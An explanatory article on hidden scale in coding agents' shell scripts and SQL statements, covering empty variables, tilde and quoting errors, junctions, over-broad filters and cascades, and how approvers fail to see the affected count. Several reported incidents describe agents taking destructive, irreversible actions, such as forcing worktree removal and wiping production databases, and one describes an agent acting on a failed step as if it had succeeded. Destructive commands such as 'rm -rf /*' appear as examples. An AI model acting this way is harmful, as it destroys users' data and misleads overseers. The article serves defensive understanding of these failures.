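# Hidden scale in loops, shell scripts and bulk queries written by coding agents

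## What a single tool call can contain

A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", then reads files, writes code and runs commands until it judges the work complete. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply chain security, defines a coding agent as a model plus a *harness*, the program that runs the model in a loop. The model is a large language model and only produces text. To act, it emits a *tool call*, a structured request to run one tool, which the harness carries out.

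Some tools do one narrow thing, such as replacing a passage in a file. Others accept commands in a general-purpose language, such as shell commands for the operating system or queries in SQL, the language most databases use. A command of a few words can change every file in a directory or every row in a table. The number of files or rows is seldom clear from the command itself, because it depends on what the directory or table contains when the command runs.

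### How a session proceeds

A tool call is a small piece of data. An example from OpenAI's agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) contains the tool's name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which displays a file), the directory to run it in and an identifier. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either requests another call or writes a closing message to the user. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of calls before writing that message.

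Anthropic describes a typical short session in its documentation. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. Claude runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again, and they pass. Only one of these five tool calls is meant to change a file.

Before a tool call runs, an *approver* decides whether to allow it, starting from the text of the proposed call. The approver can be a person, a set of rules or another model, and Claude Code offers all three. Anthropic's glossary describes permission rules that allow a call, refuse it or refer it to the user, depending on the tool's name and a pattern in its arguments. It also describes an "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions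 in this mode. Developers can add their own checks through hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points and that can block a call. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats permission checks, policy rules and human gates as a general part of harness design. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries another approach.

### Edits and procedures

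How much that text reveals depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in Edit tool takes an old passage and a new one, and replaces the first with the second. The old passage must match the file character for character, and it must occur exactly once unless the model sets an option to replace every occurrence. An approver who reads such a call sees nearly the whole change: the file, the text to be removed and the text that will replace it. Even with the replace-all option, the call changes only one file. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also shows the user a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text before it applies an edit.

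A shell command has no such built-in limit. It is a set of instructions for finding things and acting on them, and the harness passes it to the shell as a string. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the shell tool's description includes a warning to the model that the harness does not track which files a command touched, and a recommendation to run `git status` afterwards, which lists changes in a version-controlled project.

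Many shell commands make clear how much they will affect. For example, `rm notes.txt` deletes one named file. But `rm *.txt` deletes every text file in the current directory, whether there are two or twenty thousand. More generally, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, that one program can have different effects depending on its arguments and environment.

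Most bulk commands are built from a few constructions. A loop repeats commands once for each item in a list. A wildcard is a pattern, like the `*.txt` above, that the shell replaces with the names of all matching files. A recursive delete, such as `rm -r build`, removes a directory and everything inside it. An SQL filter is the condition, usually after `WHERE`, that a row must meet before the statement acts on it. Turning any of these short expressions into a full list of objects is called *expansion*, and it usually happens while the command runs, after the approver has decided.

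A database transaction bundles several steps into one all-or-nothing operation, according to the *Transactions* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a database system. The transaction determines whether the database keeps the changes (a commit) or undoes them all (a rollback), but it doesn't alter how many rows a statement reaches.

### The affected count

The *affected count*, n(c, s), is the number of objects that the command c in a tool call changes or deletes when it runs in system state s. The state includes the files on disk, the rows in the database, the current directory and the values of variables. The objects may be files, rows or something else, so a count needs a unit.

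For an Edit call on one file, n(c, s) is 1 if the old passage is there and 0 if it is not, so the call c is enough to show that n is at most 1. The text of `rm *.txt` sets no comparable limit, because n(c, s) can be any number from zero up to the number of text files present. The approver reads c, but n also depends on the state s.

A short SQL statement makes the difference plain:

`DELETE FROM tasks WHERE status = 'done';`

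Suppose a company has three databases, each with a table named `tasks`. One is on a developer's laptop and holds a few rows of sample data, one is on a shared test server, and one serves the company's customers.

| Where the statement runs | Rows in `tasks` | Affected count |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | 6 | 1 |
| Test server | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Customers' database | 9 million | 4 million |

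The forty-character statement is the same each time. Nothing in it identifies the database, since the connection is often configured earlier. An approver may know more than the statement contains. A developer who remembers that the agent is connected to the customers' database will expect a large number, but probably won't know whether it is 4 million or 400,000. An approver that checks only the command's text lacks even that knowledge, because it comes from outside the call.

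PostgreSQL reports the exact number of deleted rows after the statement runs. According to its *DELETE* page, a successful deletion returns the word `DELETE` and the row count, so the three runs would return `DELETE 1`, `DELETE 1200` and `DELETE 4000000`. By default, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, so the deletion is already final when the agent receives the count, unless someone opened a transaction beforehand. Running the same statement again would return `DELETE 0` if no one had finished another task in the meantime, because the first run already deleted the matching rows.

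A successful trial is therefore also weak evidence of what the next run will do. A developer who sees the statement remove one row on a laptop learns only how many rows it matches in the laptop's database at that time. Finding the number for the customers' database requires checking the customers' data.

### Calls, objects and the cost of restoring them

The affected count is easy to confuse with the number of calls an agent makes. Take an agent that renames a function in 40 files. It can make 40 Edit calls or write one shell command that performs the replacement everywhere, and either way 40 files change. A session of k calls makes a total of

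n(c₁, s₁) + n(c₂, s₂) + … + n(cₖ, sₖ)

changes, where each state includes the effects of the calls before it and an object counts again if a later call changes it again. The session's record gives k directly. It gives the individual terms only where the text of a call fixes them or the output reports them. A long session can consist almost entirely of reading, with a total near zero, and a session of one call can have a total in the millions.

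The effort of restoring what changed is yet another quantity, and it does not simply add up object by object. A single rebuild may restore ten thousand files in a build directory, since the build process generates them from source code, but one file of notes with no backup may be impossible to recover.

Of the harmful cases Zhong and colleagues collected whose outcome was known, they classed 31% as easy to recover from, 29% as recoverable with substantial effort, and 40% as unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss). The cases come from bug trackers, forums and social media, where people are presumably more likely to report serious losses than trivial ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how recoverable the average mistake is.

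Two calls that make the same change can differ in how easy they are to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before each edit so that the user can later rewind to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. A user who regrets the 40-file rename can therefore rewind it if the agent made 40 Edit calls, but may need version control or a backup if the agent used one shell command.

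### Why agents write bulk commands

Agents write such commands mainly for efficiency. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, which documents a feature that lets Claude call tools from code, gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, this takes 20 round trips through the model and puts thousands of expense lines into its working context. A single script can run all 20 lookups and return only the employees who overspent. These lookups only read data, but the same loop around a function that writes data would change 20 records.

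The savings are largest on bulk work. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens (units of text) with no change in accuracy. On tasks where each step needed only one or two sequential calls, the feature left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%.

Fan and colleagues found a related effect when they took away four models' dedicated file, search and web tools and left them only the shell. They tested the models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs. The largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, made 32% fewer calls on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its costs fell by 53% and 30% respectively. It also solved slightly more tasks on both. On the software issues, the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54.

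Weaker models did not share in the gain. Nemotron-3 30B solved 10.2% of the software issues, down from 25.2%, largely because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. A fourth model, Mistral-Medium-3.5, did much worse on the software issues and somewhat better on the command-line jobs. The experiment changed the instructions and the automatic checks along with the tools, so it cannot isolate the effect of packing more into each call. Still, the pattern suggests that putting more work into each call makes sense for a model that uses the shell well, and makes less sense for one that uses it badly.

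An agent's built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations, so it has to use the shell for everything else, from running a build to changing a file's permissions. In Claude Code on Mac and Linux, this now includes searching. Anthropic leaves the dedicated search tools out of the default set, and Claude uses the shell's `find` and `grep` commands instead.

Most bulk commands also do what the user wanted. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old log files does not want to confirm each one, and SQL is designed to act on many rows at once. An approver that refused every command affecting many items would produce many *false blocks*, refusals of calls that would have done no harm. Deleting 4 million finished tasks may be the maintenance the user requested, while deleting 1,200 is a serious error if the user meant only one customer's tasks. The approver has to compare the number of items affected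 with the number the user expects, and often neither number is in the text of the call.

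## Shell commands that reach more files than they name

A shell such as bash rewrites a command before running it. When an agent submits `rm *.txt`, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of the matching files and passes them to the deletion program `rm`. If two hundred files match, `rm` receives the same input as if someone had typed all two hundred names.

Apart from a few rarer steps, bash makes its replacements in this order. It first turns a tilde (`~`) at the start of a word into the path of the user's home directory. It then replaces each variable, such as `$OUT`, with its value, and each command inside `$(...)` with that command's output. It splits the results at spaces unless they are in double quotation marks. Last, it replaces wildcards with the names of matching files, and then it starts `rm`. With the recursive option `-r`, `rm` deletes everything inside each directory it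 was given, including subdirectories, before removing the directory itself.

Suppose a developer called Ana has a build directory with 12 entries that hold 3,400 files in total. An agent clears it with `rm -rf $OUT/*`, where the variable `OUT` should contain the directory's path. The `-f` option suppresses confirmation prompts and errors about missing files. The table shows what the command does when `OUT` contains that path and when it is empty.

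| Stage | `OUT` holds the build directory | `OUT` is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Typed line | `rm -rf $OUT/*` | `rm -rf $OUT/*` |
| After variable substitution | `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build/*` | `rm -rf /*` |
| After wildcard expansion | 12 names | 20 names |
| After recursion | 3,400 files | every file Ana's account may delete, perhaps 600,000 |

The numbers stay close until the last row. The 20 names in the right-hand column are the top-level folders of the whole machine, including `/home`. An approver who saw those names would recognise the mistake at once, but the typed line is the same in both columns. In terms of n(c, s), only one variable in the state s has changed.

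### Empty and mistaken variables

People wrote this bug long before agents did. On 14 January 2015, a Linux user called keyvin reported a case to Valve, the company that runs the game store Steam. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the report. keyvin had moved the Steam folder to another drive and left a symbolic link (a small file that points to another location) in its place. Steam failed to start, crashed, and reinstalled itself. keyvin then found that it had deleted every file their account owned, including those on a connected 3-terabyte backup drive.

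Two lines of Steam's start-up script explain the loss:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` holds the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, leaving the folder. The script changes into that folder and prints its full path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`. If the script can't change into the folder, the `&&` prevents the printing, and `STEAMROOT` ends up empty. The script then continues to the second line, where `"$STEAMROOT/"*` has become `/*`.

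When the path has no slash, the shell leaves it unchanged in `${0%/*}`. The script then tries to change into a file as if it were a folder, which fails and leaves the variable empty. Virtual Curiosities gives a slightly different and incorrect explanation, in which `${0%/*}` itself comes out empty.

Quotation marks did not help, because they prevent the shell from splitting a value but do not guard against a missing one. The version of `rm` on most Linux systems refuses by default to delete `/` recursively, but that safeguard did not apply because the shell had already expanded `/*` into a list of folders that did not include `/`. File permissions stopped the command from deleting the operating system, as bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* explained, but they did not protect the user's own files on any connected drive.

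Whoever wrote the script had some idea of the danger, since the comment above the deletion reads "Scary!", but nothing in the script checks the variable first (GamingOnLinux, 2015). The case is better attested than most of those involving agents, because TechRaptor reproduced the deletion on a different version of Linux. Valve said at the time that only a handful of users had reported it, according to Kotaku. The script failed only in an unusual state, and on most machines `STEAMROOT` had a value.

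A variable with the wrong value can do as much harm as an empty one. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, several users reported that Codex had deleted their files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the model had tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, and then deleted the real `$HOME` by mistake. He said most cases occurred when Codex had full access to the machine and ran without a sandbox (a restricted environment) or automatic review.

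`HOME` is the variable in which the system keeps the path of the user's home directory. Redefining it is an ordinary technique. Many programs write their settings under `$HOME`, so a developer who wants to test one without disturbing the real settings gives it a temporary home and deletes that afterwards. Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but these two lines show how easily the technique goes wrong:

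`HOME=/tmp/scratch npm test`

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

In bash, an assignment written in front of a command lasts only for that command. Suppose an agent sets `HOME` to a temporary directory this way to run tests, then runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` on the next line to clean up. By then `HOME` has its old value again, so the command deletes the user's real home directory. The same thing happens if the agent sets the variable in one tool call and deletes in the next, when the harness starts a new shell for each call. The clean-up command is identical in either case, but a temporary home might contain a few dozen files and a real one several hundred thousand.

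The best-known of these reports came from Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, who said that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost every file on his Mac. SecurityLab's *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных* (2026) reports that OpenAI called such cases rare but confirmed them, and promised changes to Codex's instructions and harness. The explanation therefore rests on the company's investigation as well as on users' posts, but it does not obviously fit every report from that week. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after asking for test data, and a mistaken home directory would not normally cause that.

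Other models have made similar mistakes. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* that the model had mistaken a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the same outlet blamed the loss of the 700 GB directory on a "variable collision". This usually means that two pieces of code use the same variable name for different things, so a command meant to delete one path can delete another.

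### Tildes and quotation marks

In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. According to *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the user's Reddit post, the agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three of the command's four targets are folders in the repository. The shell replaced the fourth with the path of the user's home directory, and `rm` deleted files there too. The user lost the desktop, documents, application data and the keychain where a Mac stores passwords. The repository seems to have been inside the home directory, since the log ended with an error because the current working directory no longer existed.

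Our only source for the loss and the command is this one user's account. The diagnosis comes from Claude, which the user asked to read the log afterwards. tamnd submitted the post to the discussion site Hacker News under the title *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*. One commenter there pointed to the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which lets Claude Code run commands without asking. With that option on, nobody would have reviewed the command before it ran. A reviewer would have had a fair chance of catching the danger because it is visible in the text, though the dangerous part is only two characters long and comes at the end of a list of harmless folders.

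How `~/` got into the command is unknown, but it may have been meant to refer to a folder literally named `~`. Only the shell expands the tilde to the home directory, so a program that tries to save something under `~/cache` without going through a shell may create a folder called `~` in the project. An agent that finds this folder and deletes it by name will delete the home directory instead. Zhong and colleagues record a similar case in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and left the tilde unescaped.

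Quotation marks would have prevented that, but their effect depends on which kind they are and what they enclose:

| Argument as typed | What `rm` receives |
|---|---|
| `~/` | the user's home directory |
| `"~/"` | a folder named `~` in the current directory |
| `"$HOME"` | the user's home directory |
| `'$HOME'` | a file or folder named `$HOME` |
| `"*.txt"` | a single file named `*.txt` |

Double quotation marks stop the shell from expanding tildes and wildcards but not variables, while single quotation marks stop it from expanding all three. An approver has to know these rules to read even a short command correctly, and the model has to apply them to write one.

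On Windows, a command may pass through two shells with different rules. Gizmochina (2026) describes a user who asked Codex for a script to remove the cache folders that Python creates. The script ran in PowerShell, which passed the deletion to the older Windows shell, `cmd`. The script used backslashes to escape quotation marks, but the escaping failed when the command passed between the shells. This reduced the path to a single backslash, which in Windows means the root of the current drive, and the command deleted the contents of the user's F: drive.

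*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports a similar loss. Codex tried to delete a small temporary folder through the same pair of shells and appears to have deleted the whole workspace. The user's best guess is that the folder's name was lost as the command passed through the shells, so the deletion applied to the current directory. Each of these accounts comes from one user, though they agree on the weak point. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, also uncorroborated, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes losing a terabyte of work when the agent tried to delete one oddly named folder.

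### Lists that exist only at run time

A small mistake in a wildcard command can delete more files than intended. With a stray space, `rm *.txt` becomes `rm * .txt`, which deletes every non-hidden file in the directory and then tries to delete one called `.txt`. What a wildcard matches also depends on the current directory. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, the agent means to enter the `build` folder and empty it. If `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails but `rm` still runs, and it empties the current directory instead. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` prevents this, because `rm` then runs only if `cd` succeeds.

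By default, `*` skips names that begin with a dot. Running `rm -rf *` at the top of a project therefore leaves the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history. Recursively deleting the project's directory by name deletes `.git` too, because recursion includes names that begin with a dot.

An approver could in principle ask the shell to expand a wildcard first and look at the result. That does not work for `find`, a program that searches a directory tree and can act on what it discovers. In

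`find . -name '*.log' -delete`

the quotation marks keep the shell from touching the pattern, and `find` does its own matching as it goes. The expanded command is the same as the typed one. The full list of files never appears anywhere unless someone asks `find` to print it.

The order of arguments also matters. `find` applies its tests and actions to each file from left to right, so `find . -delete -name '*.log'` deletes each file before checking its name and removes everything below the current directory. The correct command is `find . -name '*.log' -delete`.

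A pipe, written `|`, sends one program's output to another, and `xargs` turns that output into arguments for a further command. For example, `grep -rl TODO . | xargs rm` deletes every file in the current directory or below it that contains the word TODO. The number of files deleted depends on what the files contain, so it can't be worked out even from a complete list of file names.

`xargs` also splits its input at spaces by default. Suppose an agent uses `find . -name '*.bak' | xargs rm -rf` to remove old backups, and one of them is called `reports 2025.bak`. `xargs` passes this on as two names, `./reports` and `2025.bak`. If the project has a folder called `reports`, the command deletes it and everything in it, even though the folder didn't match the pattern. An unquoted variable whose value contains a space causes the same problem. The usual fix for `find` and `xargs` is to use the options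 `-print0` and `-0`, which separate the names with a character no file name can contain.

The list can also come from a program's own records. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Alexandre Gaubert (2026), a developer at the software company Mergify, describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale Git worktree, a separate working copy of a repository. Around 30 had built up over a few weeks. The agent suggested a clean-up, Gaubert approved it without much thought, and thirty seconds later all 29 active worktrees were gone, along with all the uncommitted changes in them. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes, but the agent had used the `--force` option, which overrides the refusal.

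### Links that lead out of the project

A symbolic link in a project can point to a folder anywhere on the machine. If that folder is outside the project, a recursive program that treats the link as an ordinary folder will reach the files there too.

When `rm -r` meets a symbolic link during recursion, it deletes the link and leaves what it points to alone. This protection depends on how the path is written, however. If `shared` is a link to a folder elsewhere, `rm -rf shared` removes only the link, while `rm -rf shared/*` empties the linked folder, because the shell follows the link when it expands the wildcard.

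Windows has a similar feature called a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but points to another location on disk. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project by following junctions. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reconstructs the events from the developer's post. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

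That old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to other directories. By the developer's analysis, the agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the live project files they pointed to, instead of removing only the links. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old copy and 48,218 were outside it, so it deleted between six and seven other files for every one the agent meant to delete.

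A check for symbolic links can miss a junction. Python's standard symbolic link test, for example, returns false for junctions, and Python had no separate test for them until version 3.12. A script can therefore check for links and still follow a junction into the directory it points to.

The deletion also reached the project's `.git` folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that this left the file history unrecoverable, and that the developer admitted to having no up-to-date remote copy. Version control protects against many agent mistakes, but a local history is stored as files inside the project, so a recursive deletion can remove it too.

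All of this comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. No one has independently confirmed the number of files, but the log's figures add up and the mechanism is familiar on Windows.

### What a delay costs

The developer put the time at 103 seconds. Dividing 48,218 files by 103 seconds gives about 468 files a second, or 466 with the rounded figure of 48,000. If the script deleted at a steady rate r, a delay of t seconds cost about r × t live files:

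| Time from the first wrong deletion to the stop | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 468 |
| 5 seconds | 2,341 |
| 30 seconds | 14,044 |
| 103 seconds (no one stops it) | 48,218 |

Five seconds is a quick response for someone who has to notice something odd, understand it and stop the command. To keep the loss below 100 files, the developer would have had to stop the script within about a fifth of a second, roughly the time a person takes to react to a flash of light. The true rate probably varied during the run, since the script was also deleting the mirror. If the 103 seconds cover all 55,550 deletions, the script removed about 539 files of both kinds each second.

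The agent was in no better position to intervene. A harness commonly returns a command's output to the model when the command finishes, so the model may not see a problem until the deletions are over. In this case the agent did ask the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but according to Antipov, the script had already finished by then.

Codex did slightly better in Shumer's case. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that when he asked what had happened, the model replied that it had noticed the problem and stopped the process while it was running, but that a large number of files had already gone. Time limits are also too slow. The command in the OpenAI forum report hit one after about 14 seconds, which is long enough to delete some 6,500 files at the September rate.

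Speed also affects what a user can recover. Deleted files often remain on a disk until new data overwrites them, but a solid-state drive may clear the space much sooner. The CyberSec Guru, a secondary source to be read with some caution, describes an agent's deletion script that ran in the background for four minutes. Afterwards, recovery software could still list the files' names, but the files contained only zeros.

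### Moves into a folder that does not exist

A command can destroy files even if it isn't meant to delete them. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, when it tried to move his files into a new folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent continued as if it had worked.

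On Windows, if `archive` is a folder, `move a.txt archive` puts the file inside it. If `archive` does not exist, the same command renames the file to `archive`. Running `move b.txt archive` next gives the second file that name too and overwrites the first. Moving ten files this way leaves one file called `archive`, with the contents of the tenth. The AI Incident Database gives this explanation, which it takes from Gupta's own analysis, and Slashdot also reports that only the last file survived.

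Each of these moves names one file, but every move after the first also overwrites a second file. Whether the moves are harmless or destructive depends only on whether a folder exists, and the agent had just issued a command that was supposed to create it.

When Gupta asked for his files back, the agent searched but couldn't find them. It concluded that creating the folder had probably "failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. It added that security limits kept it from searching outside the project directory. Gupta, posting as anuraag2601, linked to a first-hand account in the discussion *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which also quotes the agent's reply. The evidence for the episode is Gupta's word and the agent's messages, but anyone with a Windows machine can check how `move` behaves.

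The same thing can happen on Linux and Mac if a loop moves files one at a time with `mv "$f" ../archive`. Adding a slash at the end, as in `mv "$f" ../archive/`, makes the command fail if there is no such folder.

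## SQL statements whose filter is missing or matches too much

A shell command gets its list of files from names, wildcards and searches. For an SQL `DELETE` or `UPDATE`, the database builds the list by testing each row of the table against the filter, so the affected count is

n(c, s) = the number of rows r in the table for which the condition W(r) is true

An SQL statement with no `WHERE` applies to every row. With a `WHERE`, it applies only to rows for which the condition is true. Comparing anything with an empty (`NULL`) field gives a third result, unknown, so `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status <> 'paid'` does not delete an order that has no status.

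### Filters that match too much

Suppose Ana's shop has a table of 10,000 orders, 500 of them cancelled, and she asks an agent to archive the cancelled ones. The simplest mistake is to leave out the filter:

`UPDATE orders`

`SET status = 'archived';`

This archives all 10,000. Some databases and tools can refuse a statement without a `WHERE`, but many accept it by default. A misplaced semicolon can have the same effect even when the agent did write a filter:

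`DELETE FROM orders;`

`WHERE status = 'cancelled';`

The first line is a complete statement, so a client that sends statements one at a time deletes every order and then reports a syntax error in the second line. An agent that looks only at the error may conclude that no orders were deleted.

A filter can also be present but true for every row. Here the agent means to keep paid and shipped orders and delete the rest:

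`DELETE FROM orders`

`WHERE status <> 'paid' OR status <> 'shipped';`

The filter `status <> 'paid' OR status <> 'shipped'` matches every order that has a status, because no status can equal both values. Excluding both statuses requires `AND`. `WHERE 1 = 1` also matches every row. Programs that assemble queries piece by piece often start with it so that each added condition can begin with `AND`. If no condition follows, the statement applies to the whole table.

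Searching a query for the word `WHERE` does not catch filters that are always true. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that enforces formal rules on agents' tool calls. The paper lists rules that require any query containing `DELETE` or `UPDATE` to also contain `WHERE`, and one that bans `TRUNCATE`, the command that empties a table. The `WHERE` rules stop the simplest mistake, a missing filter, with almost no overhead. But `DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1 = 1` satisfies all of these rules and still empties the table.

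Grouping causes a less obvious error. Ana wants to delete Turkish orders that customers cancelled or the shop refunded:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE country = 'TR'`

`AND status = 'refunded' OR status = 'cancelled';`

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this filter matches refunded orders from Turkey and cancelled orders from any country. If Turkey has 40 refunded and 60 cancelled orders, and there are 500 cancelled orders across all countries, the query removes 540 rows instead of the 100 Ana expects. Parentheses around the two status conditions would fix it.

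Sometimes one condition is simply absent. *MATRA* (2026), a paper on threats to agent systems, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes:

`UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled'`

`WHERE created_at < now() - interval '90 days';`

The statement is valid and its filter looks sensible, but it also cancels paid bookings. Cleaning up may be harder than after a deletion, because no rows are missing and the old statuses are gone. The payment column still shows which cancelled bookings customers had paid for, but some of those may be genuine earlier cancellations.

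### Subqueries, joins and empty filters

Many filters take their values from another table. Suppose `closed_accounts` lists 25 customers who have left, and an agent wants to delete their orders:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN`

`(SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts);`

This works if `closed_accounts` has a column called `customer_id`. If the column is called `account_id` instead, the database doesn't raise an error, because SQL lets a subquery refer to columns of the outer table. It takes `customer_id` to mean the column in `orders` and checks whether each order's customer number equals itself. The statement then deletes every order that has a customer number, or no orders if `closed_accounts` is empty.

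Running the subquery by itself produces an error because no outer table supplies the column name. Writing `closed_accounts.customer_id` would also expose the mistake. The harmless and destructive versions have identical text, so an approver can't tell them apart without knowing the column names of both tables.

A join, which pairs rows from two tables, fails in a similar way if the condition that links the tables is missing. In PostgreSQL:

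`DELETE FROM orders USING closed_accounts`

`WHERE closed_accounts.closed_on < '2020-01-01';`

The statement doesn't connect orders to the accounts that placed them, so the database pairs each of the 10,000 orders with each of the 25 closed accounts. If at least one account closed before 2020, every order has a matching pair, and the statement deletes all the orders. Joining on a column that isn't unique is a milder version of this error. If an agent matches orders to closed accounts by customer name, it also deletes the orders of anyone who shares a name with a former customer.

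A query that changes no rows, and so has an affected count of zero, can still do harm if it lacks a join condition. In another *MATRA* scenario, an attacker's instructions on a web page lead an agent to join every row of a bookings table to every row of the same table. A table of m rows gives a result of m² rows, so 10,000 bookings would produce 100 million rows, enough to tie up the database for every customer.

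MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of table rows, has no `WHERE`. Its filter is itself a small document:

`db.orders.deleteMany({ status: "cancelled" })`

`db.orders.deleteMany({})`

The first line deletes cancelled orders. The second deletes every order, because an empty filter sets no conditions. A filter can also become empty when the code runs. MongoDB's JavaScript driver has an option to drop fields whose value is undefined. With it on, `{ status: s }` becomes `{}` whenever `s` is undefined, much as `rm -rf $OUT/*` became `rm -rf /*` when `OUT` was empty.

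A filter can also match too little without any warning. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write six small database changes, five times each. Each change fell under a rule that the database did not enforce, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt did not mention the rules, all 60 answers were `INSERT` or `UPDATE` statements with no check.

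When the prompt listed the rules, 40 of the 60 answers put the check in a condition, so a forbidden change would affect zero rows and raise no error. A caller who ignores the row count would assume the change had gone through. Another 15 answers checked the rule and raised an error, 4 had no check, and 1 was empty. These were changes to single records, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models write filters that are too broad. It suggests that capable models don't add safeguards to their SQL unless someone asks, and that many of the safeguards they add block forbidden changes without raising an error.

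### Deletions that spread to linked tables

The filter in this statement could hardly be narrower:

`DELETE FROM customers`

`WHERE id = 42;`

A `DELETE` statement that matches only one customer can also delete rows in other tables. Each order refers to a customer through a link called a foreign key, and the database's designer chose what happens to the orders when that customer is deleted. By default, PostgreSQL refuses to delete a customer who still has orders. If the designer wrote `ON DELETE CASCADE`, it deletes the orders as well, then anything linked to those orders by a cascading key, and so on.

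For a row r, the total number of rows deleted is

D(r) = 1 + the sum of D(q) over every row q that refers to r through a cascading link

provided that no row is reachable by two routes. If customer 42 has 300 orders and each order has four line items, the total is 1 + 300 × (1 + 4) = 1,501. PostgreSQL still returns `DELETE 1`, because it counts only rows in the table that the statement names. The row count that exposes most filter errors therefore misses this one.

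Deletes from small tables near the top of such a chain are the most dangerous. A table of countries may have 200 rows, and deleting the one for Turkey could remove every Turkish customer and all their orders. The cascade setting is in the table definitions, often written years earlier by someone else, and does not appear in the statement or its output.

`TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` empties `customers` and every table that refers to it, including rows that don't belong to any customer, and then every table that refers to those tables. An agent can learn about this option from PostgreSQL's error message, because running `TRUNCATE customers` while another table refers to it returns an error with a hint to add `CASCADE`.

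### Migration commands that reset a database

An agent can also wipe a database without writing any SQL. Developers usually change a database's structure, for example by adding a column, through migrations, which are files of SQL that a tool runs in order. The approver sees the command that starts the tool, and the tool then sends its own statements.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) describes several such commands in Prisma, a widely used database tool whose engineering team he leads. `prisma migrate reset` wipes the database. `prisma db push` changes the database to match the structure defined in the project's code, and can delete data that no longer fits. What it changes or deletes depends on how the database differs from the code, so an approver would need to compare the two to predict the effect.

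In one case Madden cites, a request about a single field led to 87 tables being dropped, because the project's settings pointed at the production database. A warning may not stop an agent, since Prisma's error message includes the option that overrides it, `--accept-data-loss`. Madden says Prisma has since stopped suggesting resets, and that version 6.15 blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human consents. He is promoting a new version that removes the reset command, which gives him a reason to stress the faults of older tools, though many of those he lists are Prisma's own.

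Prisma was also involved in a deletion that a developer reported in late July 2026. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure.

To make this comparison, Prisma may need a "shadow database", a disposable one in which it replays all past migrations. It wipes the shadow database before each run without a confirmation prompt. The agent had entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the production database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of migrations.

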